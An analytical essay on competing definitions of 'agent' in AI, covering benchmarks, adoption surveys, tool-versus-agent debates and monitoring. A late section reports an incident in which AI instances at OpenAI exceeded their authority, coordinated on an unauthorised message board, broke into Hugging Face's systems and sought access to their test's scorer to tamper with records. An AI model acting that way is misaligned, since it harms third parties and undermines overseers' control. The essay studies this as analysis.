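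Researchers in the 1990s also put qualifiers before "agent". Jennings (1995) observed that "agent" covered everything from the Tip Wizard, which gave advice to users of Excel 5, to expert systems with thousands of lines of code. He divided agents into three classes, the simplest being "gopher" agents for straightforward jobs.

The qualifier usually describes the work without settling what "agent" means. The fixed chain for the failing test writes code and runs it. If Willison is right that an agent needs a loop, the chain isn't a coding agent, but a vendor with a looser definition could sell it as one. "Customer-support agent" is even less clear, because it could also mean a person. Still, a listener who hears "coding agent" knows roughly what the system can do and what might go wrong, which is often all she needs.

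Another proposal is to give each thing that "agent" can refer to its own name. In a comment below Hugging Face's glossary, a reader suggested "coding agent" or "agent CLI" (a CLI is a program operated by typing commands) for the application a developer installs, "agent definition" for the file describing how an agent should behave, and "agent instance" for a running process created from that file. A developer who installs one application, writes one file called "test fixer" and starts it in three folders has one coding agent, one agent definition and three agent instances. The reader advised against using "agent" alone, partly because programmers already use it for software that runs automated builds.

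Unlike a prefix, these terms remove an ambiguity, and a programmer can apply them without deciding what agency is. They don't help decide whether the thing in the three folders should be called an agent. Turner's "policy" also avoids that question, but only for the trained network.

### Harness and scaffold

New technical words can become ambiguous as quickly as old ones. A co-writer of Hugging Face's glossary heard many explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and then asked publicly why they "did not converge to a single explanation".

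The glossary proposes using "scaffolding" for what the model works from (the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the answer format and what it remembers between steps) and "harness" for what runs the model. In the test-repair loop, the description of `edit_file` is scaffolding, and the code that makes the edit and enforces the 50-round limit is the harness. The distinction is useful to someone training a model, who may want to rewrite the tool descriptions without changing the code that runs thousands of attempts.

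The distinction between scaffold and harness becomes less clear when a long error message has to be shortened before it reaches the LLM. The glossary puts context management under scaffolding, but later says that the harness manages the context during a run. It also repeats a common formula, "Agent = Model + Harness", which has no separate term for the scaffold. As the glossary acknowledges, Claude Code and similar products use "harness" for everything except the model.

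AISafety.info's *What is scaffolding?* uses "scaffolding" almost as broadly, for code built around an LLM to make it more capable, and calls it a "fuzzy term". It says the term's origin in AI is unclear and names a paper about PromptChainer, a visual tool for linking prompts, as an early use. The harness is part of the scaffolding in this sense, but the glossary treats them as separate parts of an agent. "Harness" has another meaning in testing, where an "eval harness" runs a fixed set of tasks and records the results.

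Hugging Face says it doesn't want to enforce one vocabulary, which is sensible, since it has changed its own emphasis. A contributor to one of the company's earlier posts recalled in a comment that the post had stressed autonomy. A year later, the contributor wrote, the popular definition seemed to be all about models and harnesses.

### Working without an agreed definition

If replacement words also become vague, researchers might do better to build things than to debate terminology. Wooldridge and Jennings considered this possibility in 1995, just after reporting Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed researchers. They wrote that if many people are developing useful applications, it hardly matters that they disagree about "potentially trivial terminological details". But they also warned that without discussion, "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to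 abuse and misuse. They evidently thought the discussion worthwhile, since they went on to propose their weak and strong notions of agency.

Willison reposted the passage in October 2024, when people were having the same argument about LLMs. There is now evidence for both halves of the passage. Programmers have built useful tool loops while disagreeing about the name, and most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had built working systems that Anthropic would call workflows. But Bent found papers on "agents" at the same conference with almost nothing in common. A team can manage without a definition because it can look at its own code, which doesn't help people searching the literature with only the word to go by.

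Engineers can make agents work together without agreeing on what "agent" means. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, standardised a language in which agents send each other messages. Each message has a sender, a receiver, content and a label for the type of message, such as "request" or "inform". A stock-keeping program could send a purchasing program a request for 20 boxes of paper, and neither programmer would need to know whether the other program learned, planned or had beliefs.

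FIPA's working definition of an agent was roughly a process that carries out the autonomous, communicating functions of an application. That was enough for a standard about messages, without researchers having to agree on what agents are in general. FIPA raised the harder questions again when it specified what the messages meant. An agent that sends "inform" is supposed to believe the statement and intend the receiver to believe it too. Anyone can check a message's format, but checking whether a stock-keeping program believes it is out of paper requires a theory of what belief is in a program.

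So without settling the dispute, FIPA could standardise the form of the messages but not all of their meaning. Engineers are now writing such standards again for systems built on LLMs. In December 2025, the standards organisation Ecma International published five standards for the Natural Language Interaction Protocol. FIPA relied on a shared list of concepts, whereas the new protocol lets each system use a generative model to translate incoming text or images into its own terms. Two systems connected this way do not need the same vocabulary, though one may still misunderstand the other.

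## Where the definitions disagree, and the effect on counts and benchmarks

Anyone who counts agents or compares their test scores must decide which systems to include. The table below applies six definitions to five systems. The thermostat is an ordinary one that switches a heater on and off. The game player is a neural network that learned a game through reinforcement learning (RL), and its weights no longer change. The workflow is the fixed chain for the failing test, in which an LLM finds the cause and then writes a correction. The chatbot's only tool is web search. The coding agent is the test-repair loop, working with the developer's permission.

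| | Sense-and-act | Control-flow | Delegate | Reinforcement learning | Goal-directed | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does it perceive and act? | Does an LLM's output set the order of steps? | Does it do a task for somebody who authorised it? | Does it choose actions and learn from reward? | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | Does it change its environment, plan towards a goal and keep track of the situation? |
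| Thermostat | Yes | No | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Game player, frozen weights | Yes | No | No | Disputed | Probably not | Disputed |
| Fixed LLM workflow | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | Probably not | Probably not |
| Chatbot with one search tool | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Unclear | Probably not |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Unclear | Probably |

No system has a firm yes in every column. The coding agent comes closest, which may be why people who work with coding agents feel that the word's meaning is settled.

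The sense-and-act column uses the broad textbook definition, so everything qualifies. Franklin and Graesser's narrower definition would probably exclude the workflow, as it excludes their payroll program, because both run once and then wait for someone to restart them.

The control-flow column lists the chatbot as disputed because its developer may or may not let it search in a loop. The game player is listed as "no" because it contains no LLM, even though it chooses every move. Builders wrote their definitions for LLM applications and would hardly object to this exclusion, but it makes the definitions unsuitable for AI in general.

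A thermostat works independently for a household, which is all that Sam Altman's wording at the launch of Operator literally requires. Most people would still call it an appliance, since turning a dial barely counts as authorising it to act. Chatbots are harder to classify. OpenAI's guide for business leaders excludes those that only answer questions, even if they call tools, yet a user who asks one for the cheapest flight to Lisbon has delegated a small research task.

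All four systems with neural networks have the same answer in the RL column because their weights are frozen and RL researchers don't use "agent" consistently for systems that have stopped learning. The column therefore doesn't separate the workflow from the coding agent, the distinction builders care about most.

The table's goal-directed column uses the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. If somebody swapped the effects of the left and right buttons, a game player with frozen weights would probably keep pressing the same buttons as before. When its correction fails, the workflow displays the new error and ends. The chatbot can search again and the coding agent can try another file, but one recovery could come from a habit learned in training, so both cells stay undecided until somebody runs the experiment. A different test would change the column. The thermostat would score very well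 on a measure based only on prediction, because anyone who assumes that it "wants" 20°C can predict every click of the switch.

In Bent's column, a game player that searches through future positions may qualify, while one that maps each screen directly to a button doesn't. The workflow's edits persist, but it fails because its developer planned the steps. The chatbot fails because searching the web doesn't change it. The coding agent's entry is only "probably" because Bent treats LLMs with tools as an edge case.

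### Four questions behind the columns

Most of these disagreements come from four questions, and changing one fact about a system at a time shows which columns depend on which.

Under the control-flow definition, whether a system is an agent depends on who sets the order of the steps. If the developer replaces the fixed chain with a tool loop, keeping the same LLM and permissions, the system becomes an agent under this definition. Its classification under the delegate and RL definitions does not change.

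Definitions disagree on whether an agent must learn. If the trainer starts updating the game player's weights again, a strict RL researcher will have no doubt that it is an agent, even though its next move will be the same with or without the updates.

A system is a delegate only if somebody gave it authority. If a developer forbids changes to a program but forgets to revoke the coding agent's access, and the agent edits the program anyway, it is no longer a delegate for that task. The other five columns stay the same because the agent's code, training and commands haven't changed.

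The last question is whether a system must be shown to have goals to count as an agent. To check for goals, the developer has to change the environment, so they make the tests load a different file and watch whether the system notices. People who use the sense-and-act or control-flow definitions have no reason to do this, because they count the system as an agent whatever the result.

Different people are able to check different definitions of "agent". Checking the order of steps requires the code, checking for learning requires the training set-up, and checking authority requires a contract or a list of permissions. Checking for goals requires experiments, and the existing ones give mixed results. A customer who buys a finished product usually knows only what permissions she gave it. When she and the vendor's engineer both say "agent", each may be using the only definition they can check.

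### What to count

Even people who agree on a definition can disagree about how many agents there are. In May 2026 Willison added to his collection Boris Mann's remark that "'11 AI agents' is meaningless as a phrase." Mann compared it to saying you have 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs for your work, which is an accurate count but gives almost no information about what gets done.

"Agent" can refer to a model, a stored prompt with some tools, a running instance or a product. OpenAI called Operator, a product, its first agent. Mistral sells an "Agents API" in which, as Willison put it, an agent is a system prompt plus a bundle of tools running in a loop. A customer who sets up one finance agent may then run it a thousand times or never.

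Anthropic's Research feature shows how much these counts can differ. To answer one user's question, a lead LLM typically starts three to five subagents that search in parallel. In the version Anthropic's engineers tested, the lead ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4. The system therefore counts as one agent by product, two by model, or four to six by running instance. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. If each instance counts as an agent, a fault in the prompt raised the number about tenfold, to 51, without getting any more work done.

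Anthropic published a much larger number in September 2026, along with its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. "At any one time" means Anthropic was counting running agents, not products or stored prompts. Neither Soni's report nor Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains whether a subagent counts separately from the agent that started it.

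The number also leaves open how many agents ran during the month, because

number running at once = number started per hour × average running time in hours

The statement would be true if Anthropic had run the same 30,000 agents for the whole of August. It would also be true if each agent had run for ten minutes and Anthropic had started 180,000 an hour, or about 134 million in the month.

For judging whether people could supervise agents, the rate of decisions is more useful than the number of agents. Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. If those decisions came from the same agents as the 30,000 places, each place produced one about every 80 seconds. People see very little of this activity directly, since automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and pass about 50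 to a human.

Mann goes slightly too far, because a count of agents can be useful if the speaker names the unit and has a reason for choosing it. A company that boasts of 11 agents usually has no such reason, but an administrator who has to revoke access after a break-in needs to know how many running instances hold a password.

People can also change a figure's unit when they repeat it. A website called The State of AI examined a viral post which claimed that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had moved to agents. The underlying figure was the share of code that Claude wrote, and people still directed and reviewed that work. The post's conclusion was false, but a share of engineers and a share of code would be easy to confuse under any definition of "agent".

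### Two papers at one conference

The disagreement causes a different problem for researchers, who rely on one another's papers and often find them by searching for a word. Bent's main example is a pair of papers with "agents" in their titles, both from the 2024 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning. *MDAgents*, by Kim and colleagues, connects several LLMs in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. *GUIDE*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train agents to play hide and seek and find treasure, with a person giving feedback as they learn.

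*MDAgents* and *GUIDE* fall in different columns of the table. In *MDAgents*, an LLM first judges how difficult a medical question is, and the software then passes the question to a single LLM or to a group that discusses it. Anthropic would probably call most of that a workflow that starts with routing. The learners in *GUIDE* are agents in the full RL sense during training, and they contain no LLM that decides control flow. Bent's own minimum would probably exclude *MDAgents*, since it recommends a decision and changes nothing until a doctor acts on it. She doesn't draw this conclusion, but it suggests that her definition would exclude some of the work that made her want one.

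Bent infers from such cases that the ambiguity makes research harder to evaluate, reproduce and explain to the public. The two papers show that "agent" covers very different work, but they are weaker evidence of harm, because a specialist who opened either one would learn within a page what kind of system it described. Bent writes of "documented costs" but gives no example of a failed replication or a misapplied result that occurred because two researchers meant different things by "agent".

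The ambiguity is more likely to cause problems for people who combine many papers. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework*, for example, sorts agents into reactive, cognitive, hybrid and learning ones, and recommends the reactive kind for quick responses to events. A program that blocks a network address as soon as it detects a known attack might count as a reactive agent under this scheme, but Bent's minimum requirements exclude purely reactive systems. Two careful reviewers collecting everything on "agents for cyber defence" could therefore end up with different papers and different success rates. This is plausible, but it remains a prediction until somebody compares two such reviews.

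### What the benchmarks test

Bent also argues that each agent benchmark emphasises whatever its creators had in mind, without properly defining an agent. She cites *τ-bench*, *AgentBench* and *SmartPlay*, which do test very different things.

*τ-bench*, by Yao and colleagues (2024), has an LLM act as a customer service employee for a shop or an airline, while another LLM plays the customer. The tested LLM has tools for changing orders or bookings and a written policy to follow, and its score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the correct state. The benchmark tests a delegate, since success includes refusing requests that the company doesn't allow. *AgentBench*, by Liu and colleagues, uses eight environments, including a command line, a database, a card game and a web shop, and is closest to a test of the tool loop. *SmartPlay*, by Wu and colleagues, has an LLM play six games,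 including Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Tower of Hanoi, which are meant to test abilities such as planning ahead and learning from earlier rounds.

Bent is right that a high score on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence of ability on the others. A system could follow an airline's refund policy perfectly and fail at the Tower of Hanoi. She is less right if she means that the benchmarks rest on no stated notion at all, since *τ-bench* and *AgentBench* both describe their tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes. Both adopt RL's account of an environment and, like RL, lack a model of an agent, which is the gap Abel and colleagues complained about.

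Two laboratories that disagree about whether an LLM is an agent would get the same result on *τ-bench* if they used the same model, harness and settings. To run the benchmark, they need to know what the LLM can see, which tools it has and how the database should look afterwards.

The choice of score can matter more than the definition. *τ-bench* introduced pass^*k*, the chance that a system succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently 90% of the time, pass^1 is 0.9 and pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Somebody who tries a coding agent on a branch and throws away the failures can use the 0.9 figure, but an airline that lets a system rebook passengers all day needs to know how quickly pass^*k* falls as *k* grows.

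Later work found a serious fault in *τ-bench*. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu and colleagues reported that a system that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. In some tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so a system passes if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it never calls a tool. This is a demonstrated measurement error, because a score of 38% would suggest modest competence where there was none.

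The benchmark's error is only partly about the word "agent". Its designers might have noticed the problem sooner if they had required every agent to change its environment, as Bent does. But a good delegate should sometimes change nothing. A human employee who refuses an improper refund has done her job, and the difficulty is to distinguish her from a colleague who ignored the request. A better definition of "agent" can't make that distinction, but a better scoring rule can, for instance by also checking what the system told the customer.

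A comparison can also mislead because nobody has defined what is being compared. Anthropic reported that its Research system, with an Opus 4 lead agent and Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. In the same article, which Willison quotes, the engineers say that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On those averages, the multi-agent system would have used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent (15 / 4 = 3.75). The result may well matter to a customer who needs the answer and can pay for it, but it does not show that several agents are better than one with the same token budget.

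Bent wants benchmark developers to state which of her dimensions they measure, which would help readers choose a test. But reporting the model, harness, tools and token budget would probably help more in comparing two scores, and researchers can do that without agreeing on what an agent is.

### What adoption surveys asked

Businesses and journalists encounter the ambiguity of "agent" mostly in statistics about how many companies use agents. In one of the best-known surveys, run by the consulting firm McKinsey, 62% of respondents' organisations were at least experimenting with agents (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2025*, 2025). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers a repeat of the survey, with 1,719 people in May and June. Anthropic, which sells models for building agents, has published one survey of more than 500 technical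 leaders and another, in *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), of 1,260 social scientists.

| Survey | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues, mid-2025 | AI agents, at least experimenting | 62% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, mid-2026 | AI agents, scaling in at least one business function | 40% of organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more; 22% of smaller ones |
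| Anthropic, technical leaders | Agents deployed for multi-stage workflows | 57% |
| Anthropic, social scientists, early 2026 | Coding agents that write and run analysis code, adopted for research | 20% |

The spread from 20% to 62% may partly reflect the vagueness of "agent", but the surveys also differed in their respondents and thresholds. The thresholds included experimenting, deploying, adopting and scaling. A technical leader surveyed by an AI company is also more likely than a sociologist to work somewhere that uses AI.

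McKinsey's 2026 survey used one definition of "agent" throughout, but its results support three accurate adoption rates, depending on the threshold for adoption. Tinkoff and colleagues give figures for 595 respondents from larger organisations and 1,035 from smaller ones. Adding up everyone who was at least experimenting with agents gives 73% and 59%, or about 64% for the two groups together. About 29% of the combined group were scaling agents in at least one function, such as marketing or human resources, and 12% were scaling them in IT, the most common function.

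The threshold also affects how quickly the use of agents appears to be spreading. Among larger organisations, the share at least experimenting with agents rose from 70% to 73% in a year, while the share scaling them rose from 27% to 40%.

McKinsey's definition is fairly demanding. Its questionnaire described agents as "AI systems based on foundation models that act in the real world" (foundation models are large, general-purpose models such as LLMs) and that can autonomously plan and execute multiple steps in a workflow. The requirement to plan should exclude the fixed chain for the failing test. But the word "workflow" could confuse some respondents. McKinsey uses it in the ordinary business sense of a series of tasks, while an engineer who learned the term from Anthropic would take it to mean a type of system that is distinct from an agent.

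Of the 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own work and whose role McKinsey reports, 72% were executives or senior managers. They would know whether their company had bought or built something called an agent, but they might not know whether an LLM or a developer chose its steps. They may therefore have answered based on the product's name.

Nobody knows how many respondents would have answered differently after looking at the code. The number could be large, since four in five of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had built predefined workflows. If only one in five of the organisations scaling agents in McKinsey's survey had a system that planned its steps, the 29% would fall to about 6%. That is close to a worst case, because an organisation with several systems needs only one that qualifies. Pan and colleagues' sample also wasn't representative, so the true share could be anywhere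 between about 6% and 29%.

Differing definitions probably distort adoption figures, but the size of the effect is unknown because none of these surveys measured it. To do so, a survey would have to give half its respondents one definition and half another, or check a sample of the systems that people report.

More specific questions give answers that are easier to interpret. The survey of social scientists named Claude Code as an example of a coding agent and required that the tool write and execute code by itself, which respondents could check for the tools they used. Of the same respondents, 81% had tried a chatbot in their research, especially for writing code and editing prose. If the survey had asked only whether they used "AI agents" for code, some of the 81% would presumably have said yes. But the gap between 81% and 20% isn't purely a matter of definition, because trying a chatbot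 takes less commitment than adopting a coding agent.

McKinsey, too, asked separately about software coding agents. About two in ten respondents said their organisations were scaling them, rising to 31% among respondents from larger organisations. This is probably the most reliable of McKinsey's agent figures, since builders agree more about coding agents than about other kinds. By contrast, Anthropic found that nearly 90% of the organisations it surveyed used AI to assist with coding. Someone who treated AI assistance, coding agents and agents as the same thing could confuse the two figures.

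One study is based on what the software did rather than on what people said. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, in which software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls by agents through the company's public interface for developers. This is good evidence that coding makes heavy use of agents, but it doesn't show that they "barely exist" elsewhere. The rest of the calls came from other uses, and some jobs may take far more calls than others. If a coding agent makes 100 calls to finish a job and a booking agent makes two, one coding job produces as many calls as 50 booking jobs. Supporting the headline would require a count of jobs, users or firms.

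### Agent washing

Buyers worry that some vendors are "agent washing", which means relabelling an older product as an agent. The usual figure comes from a June 2025 press release by Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on buying technology. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real. It said vendors were rebranding assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed sequences of clicks and keystrokes) that lacked substantial agentic capabilities.

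About 6.5% would be genuine if "thousands" meant 2,000, and about 2.6% if it meant 5,000. The press release didn't name the 130 or describe a test that an outsider could repeat. So the figure is an informed opinion from a firm that talks to many buyers and sellers, and other articles that repeat it haven't added any evidence.

A list of vendors wouldn't be enough without a definition, either. If a program files an employee's expenses through a fixed series of clicks, a vendor who calls it an agent is misusing the word by the control-flow definition. He is using it correctly by the delegate definition, because the program does authorised work for somebody. Whether he deceived his customers depends on what he promised the program would do. They can still fairly complain if he led them to expect a system that copes when the expense form changes.

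The evidence is mixed on how often products are renamed "agents" without a change in design. In the products Weber examined, a change of name from "copilot" to "agent" tended to come with a change of design. But most of the builders Pan and colleagues interviewed called their predefined workflows agents, even though they were speaking to researchers rather than selling to customers. At least some apparent agent washing is probably engineers using the broad sense of the word in good faith.

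## How the ambiguity affects debates on safety and law

Misunderstanding the word "agent" may lead a buyer to pay for a product she doesn't need. It can do more harm in debates about AI risk, where people may conclude from the word alone that a product is dangerous or safe.

### Two faulty inferences

Somebody who has just read about coding agents might reason like this:

1. This product is an agent, because its LLM calls tools in a loop.
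2. Agents pursue goals of their own.
3. So this product pursues goals of its own.

The first step is true by the builders' definition and the second by the decision theorists'. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "agent" changes its meaning between them. If each speaker replaces the word with what he meant, the first step becomes "an LLM calls tools in a loop", and the second becomes "systems which choose actions for their expected outcomes have goals". Connecting the two requires evidence that LLMs in tool loops choose their actions that way, and the experiments with mazes and block towers gave mixed results on that point.

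The word "goal" makes the mistake easier. In Willison's definition it is only a stopping condition, which a developer supplies by typing "fix the failing test". A goal of the LLM's own would be something it brought to the job without being asked, and this would change what the developer should expect. If the LLM valued passing tests for their own sake, it would have a reason to prevent her from cancelling the job halfway. Nobody can infer such a reason from the fact that the harness contains a loop. (The conclusion may still be true of some products. It just needs other evidence.)

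The reverse error starts from the stricter definition:

1. An agent is a system with goals of its own.
2. Nobody has proved that this product has any.
3. So it is not an agent.
4. Only an agent could delete a database or spend a customer's money unaided.
5. So this product could not do so.

The third step here is a mistake because a lack of proof is not proof of absence. The fourth is plausible only if "agent" means anything that acts, but step 1 defines the word differently. To delete a database, a program needs a command that deletes it and permission to run that command. Without mentioning goals, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts chatbots, which often cause harm when a person acts on what they write, with agentic systems, which can cause harm directly.

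A worried customer and a dismissive vendor could make these two errors about the same product and argue about whether it is "really" an agent, when they would learn more by reading its list of permissions.

### Tool AI and agent AI

Safety researchers were debating a version of this question well before LLMs could call tools. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He argued that the institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. In his account, both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows the result to a person, along with alternatives and likely consequences, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route that the driver can ignore.

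Karnofsky also denied that Google Maps has a utility function that drives it, so goals play some part in his contrast. But his two schemes differ at the execution step, which makes his "agent" closest to the sense-and-act meaning. The single call for the failing test is a tool, because it only displays a suggestion. The fixed chain falls on the agent side because its code applies the correction without asking, although Anthropic would call it a workflow. If the developer has to approve every command, the tool loop becomes more like a tool, even though the LLM is unchanged. Requiring approval makes the loop safer only if she has time to read the requests.

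The writer Gwern Branwen replied to the general idea of building tools rather than agents in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He used "agent" in the reinforcement learning (RL) sense and gave two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. First, a system that has to wait for a person's approval is slower and less useful, which puts it at an economic disadvantage. Second, deciding which data to look at, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source are also actions, so a system trained to choose them well should become better at answering questions too. "Want" in his title is a figure of speech for these pressures and doesn't imply that tools have desires.

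The market has mostly gone the way Gwern expected. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues documented, 24 were released or received major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. His second reason also fits the search chatbots described earlier, since a chatbot that can search again after a poor result should find more information than one whose code searches only once. But LLMs got most of their broad knowledge from predicting text, without taking any actions in the RL sense, which complicates his argument. Karpathy's early attempt to train a web-browsing agent by trial and error failed because it lacked such a model. Even if Gwern is right on every point, his argument shows that companies will build systems that act and learn from reward, not that those systems will have goals that outlast a task.

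In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues worry that training a powerful system to imitate or please people may give it goals that nobody intended, including self-preservation. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning what a system is in a position to do. They propose building a "Scientist AI" that would keep the intelligence and have as little as possible of the other two. One part of it would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect the uncertainty.

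"Non-agentic" in this sense is a much stronger claim than "not an agent" in Anthropic's sense. In terms of goals, the fixed chain is no closer to being a Scientist AI than the tool loop is, because both call the same LLM, which its maker may have trained on rewards. A vendor who tells customers that a product is "a workflow, not an agent" is describing the order of its steps, which doesn't address what Bengio and colleagues fear.

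One use that Bengio and colleagues suggest for a Scientist AI is checking what other AI systems propose to do. Whether this arrangement counts as agentic also depends on the sense used. Suppose the Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance that a command will cause serious harm, and the harness blocks any command above 1%. The estimate then determines what happens next, as with the router, and nobody has to approve the result. The combined system is an agent by Karnofsky's test, but Bengio and colleagues could still call the estimator non-agentic, provided its estimate depends only on the evidence about the command.

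The causal test from the section on goals could be used to check this. Somebody could raise the limit from 1% to 5% and tell the estimator. The command is as risky as before, so its answer should still be 3%. An estimator that changed its answer because the answer now had a different effect would be steering towards an outcome, which the design is supposed to rule out.

### The language of the Hugging Face incident

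In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, AI systems broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) attributed the break-in to "several AI models", while a photo caption in the same article used "AI agents".

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. In the report, "agent" normally means a running instance, one copy of a model working on one task with its own record. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents that communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. But all or nearly all of the attackers were instances of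 two models, an internal research model (about 95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public (about 5%).

The count of 700 instances is useful to a security team, because each instance can act separately and has to be stopped. It is less useful as evidence about what AI systems tend to do. Of the 533 instances that were already using the message board before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. We would learn something about people in general if 533 strangers had done that, but these instances mostly had the same weights, worked on similar tasks and read each other's messages. Their choices were far from independent, so the figure is strong evidence only about one model in one situation.

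The instances chose their own names, which confused even the investigators. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the instances' joint projects, and did not learn until its third visit that it was an agent's name for itself. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so METR had "analysis agents", which were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. The report therefore uses "agent" for both the systems under investigation and the software that investigated them, and in some cases these were the same model.

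METR also ascribes motives to the agents, in wording that becomes stronger in stages. It calls the text that the LLMs produced before they acted chains of thought. Analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 instances that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tagged the reasons they found. The tags' column heading is "Detected apparent reasoning for joining", but the caption below it says that the agents "had a variety of motives". An instance could have several tags; 97 got one for wanting information about, or access to, the program that would score their test, and 21 got one for helping their peers.

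Each stage adds an assumption. The written reasoning is an observation, the tag is one LLM's interpretation of it, and a motive is a cause of behaviour, which the text may not reveal. METR warns that it had no time to inspect the tags in detail. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the instance it was reviewing, which may have influenced some of the reported motives. METR usually hedges its own conclusions with words like "seemed", but people who repeat them tend to drop the hedges.

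Some talk of beliefs and motives still seems justified. Many instances behaved as if the scoring program would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had set up no such check. The instances' interest in altering the records makes sense only if we attribute a false belief to them, much as we would to a mouse that looks for cheese in the wrong place.

The instances' motives are harder to determine. Wanting a high score on their own task would explain much of their behaviour, but some instances risked failing that task to run experiments that could only help others, and METR writes of altruism. However, a researcher at OpenAI noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and METR thinks the instances may have treated one another's messages as instructions. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose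 in training. The explanations predict different behaviour, because an instance that valued its peers' success should help them without being asked, while one that merely followed requests should stop helping when the requests stopped.

One episode looks a little like a test of whether a model was pursuing a goal. An instance that had coordinated much of the earlier work apparently hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own task. When the instances it sent to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as a system pursuing a goal would once the attack stopped being useful. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, and METR points out that it may have just run out of budget. Somebody would have to rerun the model with and without the connection to find out, and METR couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

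Readers went further than the report did. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, describes the report's subject as "behavior and motivations", although the report's title uses "reasoning" instead of "motivations". A reader replied that the problem might be simpler: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating or hiding information can be useful for that. This explanation still attributes a goal to the system, but it is the goal OpenAI assigned.

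Another reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, took the opposite view. One instance had refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and the reader wanted its name published so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered". It is unclear what would be honoured, because the run is over and the weights that produced it very probably also produced hundreds of instances that joined.

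The incident also shows that the reverse inference is flawed. Hugging Face suffered a break-in even though nobody has established that either model has lasting goals. In the delegate sense of "agent", the attackers had gone far beyond their authority, whatever their motives. One instance even wrote that the user had authorised only the target of the test.

### Definitions in reports, standards and law

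Officials who write about agents have to choose a meaning, and their choices vary as much as everyone else's. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review written by independent experts, came out in January 2025. It described an AI agent as a general-purpose AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it carries out tasks with several steps, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. The fixed chain doesn't meet this definition because it neither plans nor adapts. The coding agent meets it if its developer leaves it alone, but arguably doesn't if she approves every command. The second edition came out in February 2026. Like the first, it informs policy without prescribing any, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources that was updated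 in June 2026.

Staufer and colleagues needed a rule that several people could apply to real products, so they turned four abstract properties into requirements. For example, an agent had to be able to pursue complex goals such as "make money", which in practice meant reliably making at least three tool calls on its own and accepting a task without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be able to change things on a computer and choose its own tools.

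So "goal complexity" became, in part, a count of tool calls. This is sensible for an index because anyone can check the count, but a careless reader could take the list as proof that 30 products pursue goals. Staufer and colleagues anticipated this and explained in a footnote that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and do not imply human-like intention.

To be included in the index, a system also had to be publicly available, usable without programming and general in purpose, and it needed a large audience or an important developer. These conditions keep the list short and have little to do with agency. Claude Code is included because it can do general tasks through code, while GitHub Copilot is excluded because Staufer and colleagues consider it limited to coding. The loop for the failing test probably meets the four agency criteria but wouldn't appear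 in the index, which wouldn't mean that it isn't an agent. The earlier index, *The AI Agent Index* of 2025, had a similar complication because the last step of its decision procedure allowed systems to be admitted by discretion.

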